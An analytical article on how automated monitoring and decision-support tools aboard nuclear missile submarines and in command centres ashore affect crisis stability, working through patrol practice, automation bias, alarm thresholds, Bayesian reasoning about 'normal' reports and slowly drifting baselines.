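# Automated monitoring and decision support in nuclear-armed submarine patrols: effects on crisis stability

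## Missile-submarine patrols and the idea of crisis stability

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Six states operate them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India. They send the submarines on deterrent patrols, during which each stays hidden at sea and ready to receive a launch order. Almost all patrols are uneventful, and the routines of navies, headquarters and governments depend on their knowing that nothing is happening.

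Software does part of the monitoring on missile-submarine patrols, both on board and in command centres ashore. Whether such tools make a nuclear crisis safer or more dangerous is an open question. A system that keeps reporting normal conditions may stop people from noticing a change, a risk that has received less attention than false alarms. No publicly known case shows automation aboard a missile submarine hiding the start of a crisis, but the navies that would know publish very little, so the absence is weak evidence either way. Much of the argument therefore relies on analogies with accidents, warning failures and experiments elsewhere.

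### Why states put missiles on submarines

An attacker can find missile silos and bomber bases on satellite photographs and target them years in advance. The location of a submarine in deep water is unknown, so nobody can plan with confidence to destroy it in a first strike, and a submarine that survives can fire back. Strategists call this ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. The UK government's *Defence Secretary backs Britain's nuclear deterrent for generations to come* rests its whole case on secrecy, arguing that an enemy who can never predict where the submarine is will find that the consequences of attacking far outweigh any benefit.

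States have relied heavily on that argument. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on four submarines. The United States also has land-based missiles and bombers, but about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads, or 55%, are at sea, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a summary by the Argentine defence university (UNDEF) of a yearly count by American researchers. There is disagreement over whether better sensors and machine-aided search will eventually leave submarines unable to hide.

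### How a patrol runs

A missile submarine leaves its base on the surface, visible from shore, and dives once the water is deep enough. It is exposed during the transit that follows because an adversary knows roughly where and when it started. It then spends most of the patrol moving slowly and quietly within an area assigned by planners ashore. The crew listens for other vessels and for orders, and transmits almost nothing. On British submarines, most of the crew work for months without knowing which part of the ocean they are in, because only a select few are allowed to know the position.

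A navy that keeps one submarine always at sea ends each patrol only when another boat is ready to take over, so a fault in the relief boat can prolong the patrol. When HMS Vengeance was due home in November 2026, her relief developed a fault and had to return to base, which added at least a week to the patrol, as Altman and Newdick (2026) report in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*.

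### Fleets and patrol lengths

The United States has 14 Ohio-class boats, eight at Bangor in Washington State and six at Kings Bay in Georgia, each with 20 missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* puts eight to ten of them on patrol at any time. The lower figure seems more reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that two boats are in overhaul, which leaves twelve. The US Navy has long given the average cycle as 77 days at sea and 35 in port, with two crews taking turns, so about eight of the twelve would be at sea at once. The Navy is buying 12 Columbia-class boats as replacements and plans to extend the life of at least one Ohio-class boat to cover delays, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Chief of Naval ops details new Ohio SSBN extension strategy* (2026).

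France has four boats, has kept at least one at sea since 1972, and runs patrols of roughly ten weeks. Russia has about a dozen, divided between its Northern and Pacific fleets. China has six of its Type 094 class, and the US Defense Department believes that it now keeps one at sea nearly all the time. India commissioned its second boat in August 2024, had a third on trials in 2025, and does not claim to keep one at sea continuously. These boat counts are fairly reliable, because shipyards and piers are visible in satellite photographs, but patrol counts are much less so. One of the few reliable patrol counts is old. Kristensen (2009) used US Navy records released under the Freedom of Information Act to count 31 American patrols in 2008, more than those of Russia, France, Britain and China combined.

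Practice has changed most visibly in Britain. It has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969, and its present Vanguard class was built for patrols of three to four months, as Popular Science notes in *Nuclear submarine returns from record-breaking 217 days underwater*. Patrols by the previous class rarely ran much past 60 days, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which opposes the force. The longest patrol of 2023 lasted 195 days. When a boat returned in March 2025 after 204 days, the last eight patrols had all exceeded five months, according to Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025). Patrols of 203 and 205 days ended in October 2025 and April 2026, and HMS Vengeance was on patrol for 217 days, from 12 April to 15 November 2026.

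These figures come from outside the Ministry of Defence, which does not disclose patrol lengths. Fakti points out in *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* that analysts got the 217 days by counting from the date observers saw the boat leave to the date they saw it return.

British patrols are very long because too few submarines are in working order. The four boats are between 27 and 33 years old but were designed to last about 25, and one of them, HMS Victorious, has been in refit since 2023. UK Defence Journal traces much of the strain to a 2010 decision to delay the replacement class by five years, which reportedly saved £750 million in the short term but cost billions later. The first replacement should arrive in the early 2030s, so very long patrols may well be normal for several more years.

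A longer patrol gives a crew more time to get used to nothing happening, and more time for political conditions to change before the submarine returns. Keir Starmer was prime minister when Vengeance sailed and had left office by the time she came back. There is little public evidence on how well crews keep watch in the seventh month of a patrol. Vigilance does not necessarily decline with time, since crews drill, rotate through watches and know the purpose of the patrol.

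### One-way communication

Seawater blocks most radio waves, but very-low-frequency signals penetrate to a limited depth, so navies use them to broadcast to submarines. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the American system in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Powerful transmitters at about ten fixed sites around the world send messages to the submarines continuously. If an attack destroyed the ground stations, Navy E-6B Mercury aircraft could relay the president's orders. A submarine can receive the signal without surfacing by rising to a shallower depth and trailing a long floating wire or a buoy.

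The crew receives messages but does not answer them, because a reply is dangerous. Anyone who picked up the boat's signal could start working out where it came from.

The crew of a missile submarine on patrol has two sources of information about the outside world, broadcasts from shore and the submarine's own sensors. Sonar can detect a merchant ship, a fishing fleet or possibly another submarine, but the crew will learn of an ultimatum, a mobilisation or a change of government only if somebody ashore chooses to tell them. If a message is ambiguous, the commander can break radio silence to ask what it meant, but doing so risks revealing the submarine's position.

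Headquarters, in turn, knows little about the submarine. It hears nothing from the boat and takes the silence to mean that all is well. A submarine in serious trouble, or one that an adversary has quietly begun to follow, may look the same from ashore as one on a trouble-free patrol.

Family messages show how such a channel can mislead. A British submariner may receive one "Familygram" a week, of up to 120 words, and is not allowed to reply. Naval staff read each message first and can remove bad news that might upset the sailor's work. A sailor who knows this learns very little from a cheerful message, because it would arrive whether or not something had gone wrong at home. Nothing public suggests that navies filter operational traffic this way. But the value of any "all is well" message depends on what the sender would have transmitted if something were wrong, and the recipient has to learn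 that from another source.

Saltini and her co-authors note that some nuclear command systems treat a loss of communication as evidence of an attack. A broadcast with no new orders therefore means something very different to a submarine crew than no broadcast at all. Continuous transmission helps the crew tell the two apart.

### Two sides that each fear the first blow

Second-strike forces matter because of their effect on crises. Writing in 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer give the usual definition of strategic stability as a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. Crisis stability means that, in a crisis, neither side would gain by striking first or fears that the other would. The fear matters as much as the gain, as an example with invented numbers shows.

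Suppose that two hostile states, A and B, keep all their missiles on land at known bases, so that whoever strikes first destroys nearly all of the other's missiles. If B strikes first, A suffers a harm of 10. If A strikes first, it suffers a harm of 1, from the few missiles B can still fire back. If neither strikes, the harm is zero. Let *p* be the probability that A's leaders assign to B being about to attack. A's expected harm is then 10*p* if it waits and 1 if it strikes. Once *p* rises above 1 in 10, striking first looks less harmful, even though A never wanted a war. B's leaders can make the same calculation. They also know that A's leaders can make it, which gives them a reason to raise their own estimate of the chance of an attack, and A's leaders can see that too.

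If both arsenals are on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike by A no longer prevents retaliation, so A also loses 10 by striking first. Its expected loss from waiting is 10*p*, which is never more than 10, so A gains nothing by striking first, however frightened its leaders are. If A came to believe that it could sink half of B's submarines before they fired, its expected loss from striking first would drop to about 5, and the tipping point would drop to *p* = 1 in 2.

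This reasoning leaves out much that real leaders weigh, including the horror of a nuclear strike, but it is widely accepted that vulnerable forces increase the incentive to strike first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general John Shanahan argues that if an adversary could reliably locate a state's submerged missile submarines, the state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentives to strike pre-emptively would grow. The SIPRI report predicts that large and varied arsenals will stay fairly secure in the near term and raises more concern about small ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

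In the land-based version, everything depended on *p*, a belief that leaders form from reports. Most of those reports reach them through machines.

### Decision support and the normal report

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. The submarine broadcast is one part of it. By some estimates, American NC3 is made up of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, many of which also serve conventional forces.

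A decision-support tool is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. SIPRI distinguishes descriptive tools, which organise what the sensors have collected, from predictive tools, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive tools, which recommend a course of action. On a submarine, a plot of nearby ships would be descriptive, a forecast of their positions in an hour predictive, and a suggested turn prescriptive. SIPRI also warns that presenting information can by itself shape a decision. Much of the public argument concerns recommendations, because a machine that proposes a strike is alarming. A display that shows nothing unusual may get less scrutiny because it makes no recommendation.

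Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time, under extreme stress and working from ambiguous information. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer turns the boat sharply because the software has labelled a trawler as a warship. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the software misses the trawler and nobody looks at the raw sonar data.

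In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov avoided a commission error by choosing not to report a false missile alarm as real. In an omission error, there is no alarm to doubt. Someone whose equipment shows a quiet sea has to think of questioning it unprompted, on a day that seems no different from those before it.

A normal report here means any display, message or silence that its users take to mean that conditions are within expected limits. Examples are a clear sonar screen, a broadcast with no new orders and, for headquarters, a submarine's silence. People could not run a patrol, or get through a tense week between nuclear powers, without relying on such reports. A true one can keep a frightened leader's *p* low when it should be low, but a false one leaves the leader calm while an attack, or a misunderstanding that could lead to one, is already developing. The two look identical to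 the person reading them, so the question is when a normal report helps a crew, a headquarters or a leader, and when it misleads them.

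## Which patrol and command tasks are automated today

Computers have handled some patrol tasks, such as processing sonar data and monitoring the reactor, since the Cold War. Older automation follows rules written by programmers, while newer machine-learning software derives its rules from large numbers of examples. Nearly all the automation that outsiders can confirm is in service on missile submarines and in nuclear command is the older, rule-based kind.

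Navies announce what equipment they buy but reveal very little about how well it works. Detection ranges, classification error rates, alarm settings, patrol areas and the recordings a boat brings home are secret, as are nuclear war plans and much of the software that supports them. Public knowledge of the tasks on board therefore comes mostly from general engineering and from attack submarines, which navies discuss slightly more openly.

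### Sonar and the contact picture

A missile submarine on patrol relies on passive sonar, which picks up sound without sending any out. Software combines the signals from many underwater microphones into beams, each pointing in one direction. It plots the loudness on every bearing over time, so a passing ship appears as a streak. Engines and pumps give off steady tones, so the software also splits the sound into frequencies and compares the pattern with recordings of known vessels. It may propose a label, such as "trawler". An operator watches and listens, accepts or changes the label, and reports to the officer of the watch, who decides what to do.

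Automated sonar processing is in service on every modern missile submarine. It is much less clear how far crews rely on the software to label contacts. The US Navy has refreshed its sonar computers every few years since the late 1990s, so an old Ohio-class boat can run fairly new software. No navy publishes how often such software misses a quiet contact.

The next task is to turn bearings into positions. Passive sonar gives a contact's direction but not its distance, which has to be worked out from how the bearing changes. The bearing drifts at a rate equal to the contact's speed across the line of sight, relative to the submarine, divided by its range. A ship 5 km away crossing at 5 metres per second and a ship 10 km away crossing at 10 metres per second both drift by about 3.4 degrees a minute, so they look the same on the screen. The submarine turns to tell them apart. If the turn changes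 the crossing speed by 2 metres per second, the nearer ship's drift changes by 1.4 degrees a minute and the farther ship's by only 0.7. Software fits many such measurements to estimate range, course and speed.

The usual calculation assumes that the other ship held its course and speed throughout. If the nearer ship altered course during the turn and cancelled half the change, the software would place it at 10 km, twice its true distance. Operators can catch this error by comparing several possible solutions or by turning again, which takes time and attention.

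The command system then draws each contact as a symbol on a shared plot. Unless the design shows the difference, a symbol based on a few minutes of poor data can look as definite as one based on an hour of good data. The 2018 near miss between a British submarine and a ferry involved a plot of this kind.

### Steering, depth and the reactor

The officer of the watch orders a depth and a course, and either a computer or sailors hold them. On the Ohio class, sailors work the helm and the diving planes under a supervisor. On the newer Virginia-class attack submarines, two people do this work at a computerised station. The American Columbia class and the British Dreadnought class, both still under construction, will have similar "fly-by-wire" controls, in which a computer translates the crew's commands into movements of the control surfaces. France expects its next class in the mid-2030s, and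 few details of its automation are public.

Automatic depth control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a slow leak makes the boat heavier, the computer angles the diving planes a little more and the depth gauge stays steady. A sailor at the controls might feel the boat growing heavy. When a computer controls depth, the crew need a display that shows how much correction it is applying, as well as the boat's depth.

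In the reactor compartment, instruments measure temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and a protection system shuts the reactor down automatically if a reading crosses a set limit. Operators watch and log the readings and handle problems that don't trigger a shutdown, a division of labour that is decades old.

Finding the cause of a fault is still largely manual. In *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* (2026), US Navy lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi describe a sailor with a noisy coolant pump who spends hours comparing old logs and maintenance records, sends vibration data off the ship for contractors to analyse, and looks through several volumes of manuals. Finding the right spare part alone can take hours. They propose giving the sailor a small language model, a text-generating program that can run on a powerful laptop with no outside connection. The program would search an indexed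 library of the ship's manuals, maintenance logs and fault reports from sister ships, then suggest likely causes, draft the repair paperwork and show the source pages for the sailor to check.

They write about nuclear-powered ships in general. Both served on aircraft carriers, and neither their example nor their experience comes from a missile submarine, where the library would be harder to keep current. It needs a monthly update, which they expect to be possible in all but the strictest radio silence, but a missile submarine keeps that silence for the whole patrol. On a patrol as long as the 217 days of HMS Vengeance, the crew would miss about seven updates, and their library would have no record of faults found elsewhere in the fleet since they sailed.

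Greenbaum and Freschi's further claim that searching verified documents removes the danger of invented answers is too strong. The title of the study they cite claims only that such searching reduces the problem, and a program can still retrieve the wrong page or misread the text. Their other safeguards are more convincing, particularly the visible sources and a certification scheme that would keep the tool advisory. They compare the scheme to the surface navy's practice of still teaching paper charts to officers who will navigate by computer.

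Another proposal, closer to continuous monitoring, is to point fixed cameras at important pumps and turbines and use software that magnifies tiny movements to spot a failure early. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its Software Engineering Institute and the Naval Nuclear Laboratory are developing machine-learning models with a similar aim, to detect anomalies in naval reactor plants sooner. Such systems compare new readings with a record of past conditions treated as normal, so they depend on the machinery having been healthy when that record was made. Neither project is known to be in service on a submarine. Navies are also exploring similar aids for conventional machinery. *EngineTalk*, by Maas, Smit and Linden, presents a language-model system for ships' diesel engines, intended for the Dutch navy.

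### Scheduling, maintenance and force status ashore

Planners ashore match boats, crews, dockyard slots and patrol areas. They almost certainly use scheduling software, as any large fleet does, but no navy explains how much of a missile-submarine schedule the software proposes. The choice of patrol areas is even more secret.

Maintenance forecasting is often considered a safe first use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a one-day unclassified workshop at which 30 specialists discussed where AI might enter NC3. They broadly agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk and could help. This view is mostly sound, because there is plenty of real data, there is time to check a forecast, and a mechanic can inspect the part. Missile submarines are a partial exception, because if a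 forecast wrongly rates a component on a relief boat as healthy, the submarine waiting to be relieved may have to stay on patrol longer.

American headquarters also monitor the state of the nuclear forces and the network that connects them. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs American nuclear operations. Its NC3 Enterprise Center oversees the network day to day, including its operation, engineering and security, according to written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025). Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, did not say which checks are automatic.

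While a submarine is silent, a status entry listing it as on patrol and ready can reflect only its condition when last heard from, the plan it sailed with and the absence of bad news since, so software can update the entry every second without adding information.

### Early warning and intelligence

Early warning is the oldest and best documented use of automation in nuclear command. In the late 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters towards them. Missiles later cut the available time from hours to minutes, which strengthened the case for computers. Today infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars track the missile, and software combines their data. US Space Command is responsible for the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data,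 and STRATCOM for the integrity of the whole. Officers assess what the system shows and report their judgement up the chain of command.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) calls the existing technology semi-automated. The workshop participants classed the American fusion software as "classic" AI, meaning it follows programmed rules. They thought the government was probably also exploring machine learning, but did not know whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

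For other countries the evidence is thinner. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and attached a probability to each finding. "Almost certainly" means 95 to 99%, and "likely" means 55 to 80%. Their entries for four command tasks describe the position in 2022:

| Task | United States | Russia | China |
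|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of an attack | Rule-based fusion of sensor data in use | Very likely working to add AI to its warning radars | Roughly even chance that it is pursuing AI |
| Combining data in command centres | Rule-based software in use | Almost certainly in use | Almost certainly in development |
| Judging an adversary's intentions | Probably exploring language software to help analysts | Computer modelling almost certainly in use | None listed |
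| Retargeting missiles | Likely developing automatic reassignment of spare missiles | Automation almost certainly in use | None listed |

The third row is the most relevant to how a crisis starts. Early-warning systems detect missiles in flight, when a crisis is already well advanced. Intelligence staff look for the preparations and changes of mood that come earlier, and leaders use their summaries to judge whether this week is different from last week. If language software selects which reports an analyst reads, changes described only in the reports it leaves out may never reach the summary.

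### How far AI has entered nuclear command

American commanders have become more open about AI over the past year, though not much more specific. Correll did not mention it in his answers to the Senate committee's questions on NC3, but he promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods". By June 2026 he was in charge of STRATCOM, and he gave a joint interview with the head of US Transportation Command. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the two men said their staffs were increasingly using AI and machine learning to speed up planning for routing and asset management, and Correll spoke of "an inflection point". At his command's 2026 symposium, he listed AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

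These statements are limited evidence that nuclear command uses machine learning. Routing is Transportation Command's main business, and STRATCOM has duties besides nuclear weapons, including military use of the radio spectrum. Correll did not say that machine learning is used in the warning system or in drafting nuclear options.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote an influential article on the subject in 2024, think little has fundamentally changed. They told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat", although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. They think the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and note that it used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. One reason for the delay, according to the workshop, is that much of the American nuclear network is too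 old to run such software.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues the opposite. It focuses mainly on "left of launch" operations, which are attempts to predict and prevent an enemy missile launch. Its chief example is Rhombus, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. The firm's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were right. That accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions were easy, or whether the 7,000 errors were mostly false alarms or missed events.

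Rhombus officials also say that their analysis helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that might have been mistaken for nuclear preparations. If that is accurate, a machine-aided report that activity was normal has already helped in a crisis between nuclear powers. But the account comes from the company, which has an interest in publicising its successes.

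Scharre and Depp seem right about NC3 narrowly defined. The New Republic shows AI entering the intelligence work around NC3, but contracts and company claims do not establish that the software is part of the nuclear command system. Keeping AI out of NC3 itself would give limited protection, because conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, networks and staff. The Federation of American Scientists reports a worry that analyses made for one purpose will be used for the other. A president's belief about whether an attack is coming can depend on an AI-written summary even if the warning system contains no machine learning. The workshop participants knew of no American guidance for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3, and existing commitments mostly concern the decision to launch.

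### The case for automating more

The better reason to automate tasks on missile submarines is to reduce fatigue. On patrols as long as Britain's, crews can use the hours saved on searching manuals for sleep, training or keeping watch. Smaller crews are the most familiar argument for automation, but a fairly weak one for these submarines. France's present class sails with about 110 people, compared with about 135 in the previous class, but the Columbia class is due to carry roughly as many as the Ohio class.

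Detection software can improve safety by reducing missed contacts if the operator and the software search separately, but it can reduce safety if the operator checks only what the software flags. As an invented example, if each misses one contact in ten, both search all the data, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one contact in a hundred gets past both. In practice the gain would be smaller, because faint contacts are hard for either to find. If the operator instead examines only what the software flags, and still overlooks a tenth of it, together they find 81 contacts in a hundred and miss 19, nearly twice as many as the operator would miss alone.

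Supporters of automation in nuclear command mostly want to give leaders more time to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. If staff need five minutes to confirm an attack, and the forces need ten to receive and carry out an order, a president has 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the attack in two minutes would give the president three more minutes. It might also prevent false alarms, as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams have claimed for AI in early warning. Jaganath Sankaran goes further and proposes a system that would report when no launch was under way, even if leaders were convinced that an attack was coming. Its reports would be extremely valuable if they were right, but they would come when people were least willing to believe them.

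McDonnell and colleagues list extra decision time among the possible benefits of AI and lost decision time among its risks, and could not say which effects would prevail overall. Faster analysis may encourage faster decisions, a concern the workshop participants also raised. They pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways, including by changing doctrine. Missile submarines already make one such change possible, because a government that is confident its submarines will survive does not have to decide within the half hour and can wait to find out whether the warning was true.

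## What a report of normal conditions is worth in calm and in crisis

How much a normal report should reassure people depends on how likely a change was before the report arrived, and on how often the monitor would show "normal" despite a change. In a crisis, a change is more likely, and an adversary may be trying to make the monitor miss it. A report that is convincing in a quiet month can therefore leave serious doubt in a tense one.

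### Alarm thresholds

A false negative is a normal report when something important has changed, and a false positive is an alarm when nothing important has. Most monitors combine their measurements into a single number and sound an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor measures the noise in a patrol area once a day. On unchanged days the readings follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 1. On changed days they follow the same curve centred on 3.17. The two curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The last column covers a patrol of 217 days, the length of HMS Vengeance's patrol.

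| Alarm threshold | Unchanged days with a false alarm | Changed days missed | False alarms expected in 217 unchanged days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 6% | 11 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 43% | 0.3 |

Only a better sensor, which would move the two curves further apart, could reduce both errors at once. With a given sensor, the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models the choice facing an intelligence analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for another signal. Every alert, true or false, does some harm, such as lost training. A missed attack does much more, and a warning that comes too late for the planned response counts as a miss.

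In a simpler version without the timing, the analyst should alert the leader once the probability of an attack times the harm from missing it exceeds the probability of no attack times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the analyst should alert the leader once the probability of an attack exceeds about 2%.

### The same report in calm and in crisis

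Bayes' rule gives the probability that something has changed despite a normal report:

P(change | normal report) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Here *p* is the probability, before seeing the report, that conditions have changed, *m* is the miss rate (how often the monitor shows "normal" on days when conditions have changed), and *s* is how often it shows "normal" on days when they haven't. At the middle threshold in the table, *m* is 20% and *s* is 99%.

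Suppose *p* is 0.1% in calm times. Out of 100,000 such days, 100 are changed and 99,900 are unchanged. The monitor shows "normal" on 20 of the changed days and 98,901 of the unchanged days. The chance that conditions have changed despite a normal report is therefore 20 in 98,921, or about 0.02%.

If *p* is 20% in a crisis, 20,000 of the 100,000 days are changed, and the monitor misses 4,000 of them. It shows "normal" on 79,200 of the 80,000 unchanged days. The chance that a normal report hides a change is therefore 4,000 in 83,200, or about 4.8%. This is more than 200 times the chance in calm, although the monitor's error rates are the same.

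Doctors face the same problem. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules out the disease, but *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out that this holds only when the disease is fairly uncommon among the people tested.

Deception makes a normal report less reassuring. If an adversary hides its preparations well enough to raise the miss rate to 60%, a normal report in the crisis leaves a 13% chance of change. In the earlier example of two states with vulnerable missiles, striking first began to look less harmful once A's leaders put the chance of an attack above 10%. If the change in question is B preparing to attack, a normal report without deception lowers their estimate from 20% to 4.8%, well below that point. With the higher miss rate, their estimate should stay above it.

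If A's leaders don't know about the deception, they will still calculate 4.8% and relax when they shouldn't. If they wrongly suspect deception, they will calculate 13% and stay frightened when nothing is happening. An adversary with peaceful intentions therefore has some reason not to interfere with the other side's monitoring.

A long run of normal reports may add less than it seems to. If the monitor's misses were independent from day to day, three normal reports in a row would lower the chance from 20% to about 0.2%. But if the monitor misses a change because of a lasting blind spot, it will miss the same change tomorrow, so the second and third reports add nothing and the chance stays at about 5%, where the first report left it.

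### Nobody knows the miss rate

Engineers can measure how often a monitor gives false alarms because they have thousands of quiet days to test it on, but they have very few crises on which to measure its miss rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, notes that so little evidence can leave the probabilities fuzzy. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train machine-learning systems properly.

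Even a perfect record on a handful of crises would prove little about a monitor's reliability. Suppose its makers could test it on only five crises, and it caught the change in all of them. A monitor that misses 45% of changes would still have a 1-in-20 chance of doing that. With that miss rate, a normal report would leave A's leaders just above the 10% tipping point.

A good peacetime record is weak evidence that a monitor works. If the chance of abnormal conditions on any given day is 0.1%, a broken display stuck on "normal" would be right on about 999 days out of 1,000. Users who judge a monitor by how often it has been right would trust this one, even though it could not warn them of a change.

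### How a baseline can absorb slow change

A monitor's baseline, the record of past conditions that it treats as normal, goes out of date if it never changes, because the seasons, shipping traffic and wear in the pumps all change the readings for harmless reasons. Designers can avoid the resulting false alarms by letting the baseline update itself, for example as a moving average:

*b*ₜ = λ × *x*ₜ + (1 − λ) × *b*ₜ₋₁

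Here *x*ₜ is the reading on day *t*, *b*ₜ is the baseline at the end of that day, and λ is the weight on each new reading. The monitor compares each reading with the previous day's baseline and sounds an alarm if they differ by more than 3 standard deviations.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and, ignoring noise, the readings rise by 0.25 standard deviations a day. Each day the reading moves 0.25 further from the baseline, which then closes a tenth of the gap. The gap grows until a tenth of it equals 0.25, so it settles at 2.5 and no alarm sounds. After 40 days the readings have risen by 10 and the baseline by about 7.5. A steady rise of up to 0.3 a day could go on forever without an alarm. A smaller λ would help. At 0.05, the alarm would sound on day 18, but a baseline that adapts more slowly also gives more false alarms when the seasons change.

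A cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations from a fixed baseline:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*)

Here μ is the fixed baseline and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the total, *C*ₜ, passes a threshold *h*. In this example, μ is 0, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5. The readings on the first two days, 0.25 and 0.5, do not exceed the allowance, so the total stays at zero. The next six days add 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The total reaches 5.25 on day 8 and the alarm sounds, although that day's reading is only 2.

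This comparison changes two things at once, the baseline and the test. The next table separates them and adds a slower rise.

| Monitor | First alarm, rise of 0.25 a day | First alarm, rise of 0.05 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, alarm above 3 | Never | Never |
| Fixed baseline, alarm above 3 | Day 13 | Day 61 |
| Moving baseline, cumulative sum | Day 10 | Never |
| Fixed baseline, cumulative sum | Day 8 | Day 24 |

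A monitor that adds up deviations detects the faster rise even with a moving baseline, but only monitors with a fixed baseline detect the slower rise.

The cumulative sum also works well on real readings, which are noisy. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on factory quality control, gives average detection times for a sudden, lasting shift. With the settings used here, applied in both directions, the cumulative sum takes about 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a plain limit of 3 takes 44. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 readings against one every 370. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations, at 2.6 readings against 2, so factories often run both tests together.

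Those figures assume that the engineers know the true average and spread of normal readings and that each day's noise is independent of the next day's. Neither assumption is likely to hold at sea, where weather and traffic persist for days. A fixed baseline would also trigger alarms at every harmless change of season. A sensible compromise is to keep two baselines, a moving one for daily use and a fixed one from the start of the patrol, and have a person decide whether the difference between them has a harmless explanation. No navy publishes which kind of baseline its missile submarines use.

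### Deliberate drift in the Channel, 1942

An adversary who knows that a baseline adapts can change conditions slowly on purpose. Computer-security researchers call this a frog-boiling attack, in which each step is small enough to stay within the rejection threshold.

Germany did something similar to British radar in February 1942, when it wanted to move several large warships from French ports through the English Channel to the North Sea. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR*, the Germans gradually raised the level of electronic noise on British radar for three days beforehand. The operators did not suspect jamming. They could no longer pick out real targets, and twenty-one warships escaped.

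Besides the jamming, low cloud and poor visibility hid the ships from air patrols that morning, according to the RAF's account. A new type of radar on the cliffs above Dover clearly tracked something moving north-east at 25 knots, a fast warship's speed, but the British first took it for air-sea rescue aircraft.

In this case, the people watching the screens adapted to the gradual change, so it is only indirect evidence about software. It does establish that a navy has used gradual change to hide a major movement of ships, and that a good sensor was not enough when people explained away its reading.

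### Four meanings of "normal"

A quiet display can have four different causes, and only one of them justifies the 4.8% in the crisis example.

| What happened | Example on a submarine | Chance of change, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor took a reading and it was normal | Sonar searched a sector and found only known traffic | 4.8% |
| Nothing took a reading | A contact sat in the blind area behind the boat | 20% |
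| The sensor failed | A gauge stuck at its last value | 20%, or more if an attack would make failure likelier |
| The reading was unlike anything in the baseline | Software gave a new kind of underwater drone the label of the nearest known vessel | Unknown |

Software can easily make a missing reading look like a normal one. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, the manual for a common statistics package, gives two ways for a moving average to resume after a gap in the data. It can restart from the target value or continue from the last average before the gap. Both are reasonable in a factory, but both resume as if nothing had happened during the gap. Displaying the time of the last real measurement would let the user see the gap.

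A lack of signals can be evidence of a change if that change would make silence more likely. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Japanese fleet kept radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell, who apply their model to the case, find that the silence carried considerable information and that the Americans misread it. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the logic is sound, because a fleet sailing to a surprise attack has an unusually strong reason not to transmit. A missile submarine on patrol is routinely silent, so its silence carries almost no such information.

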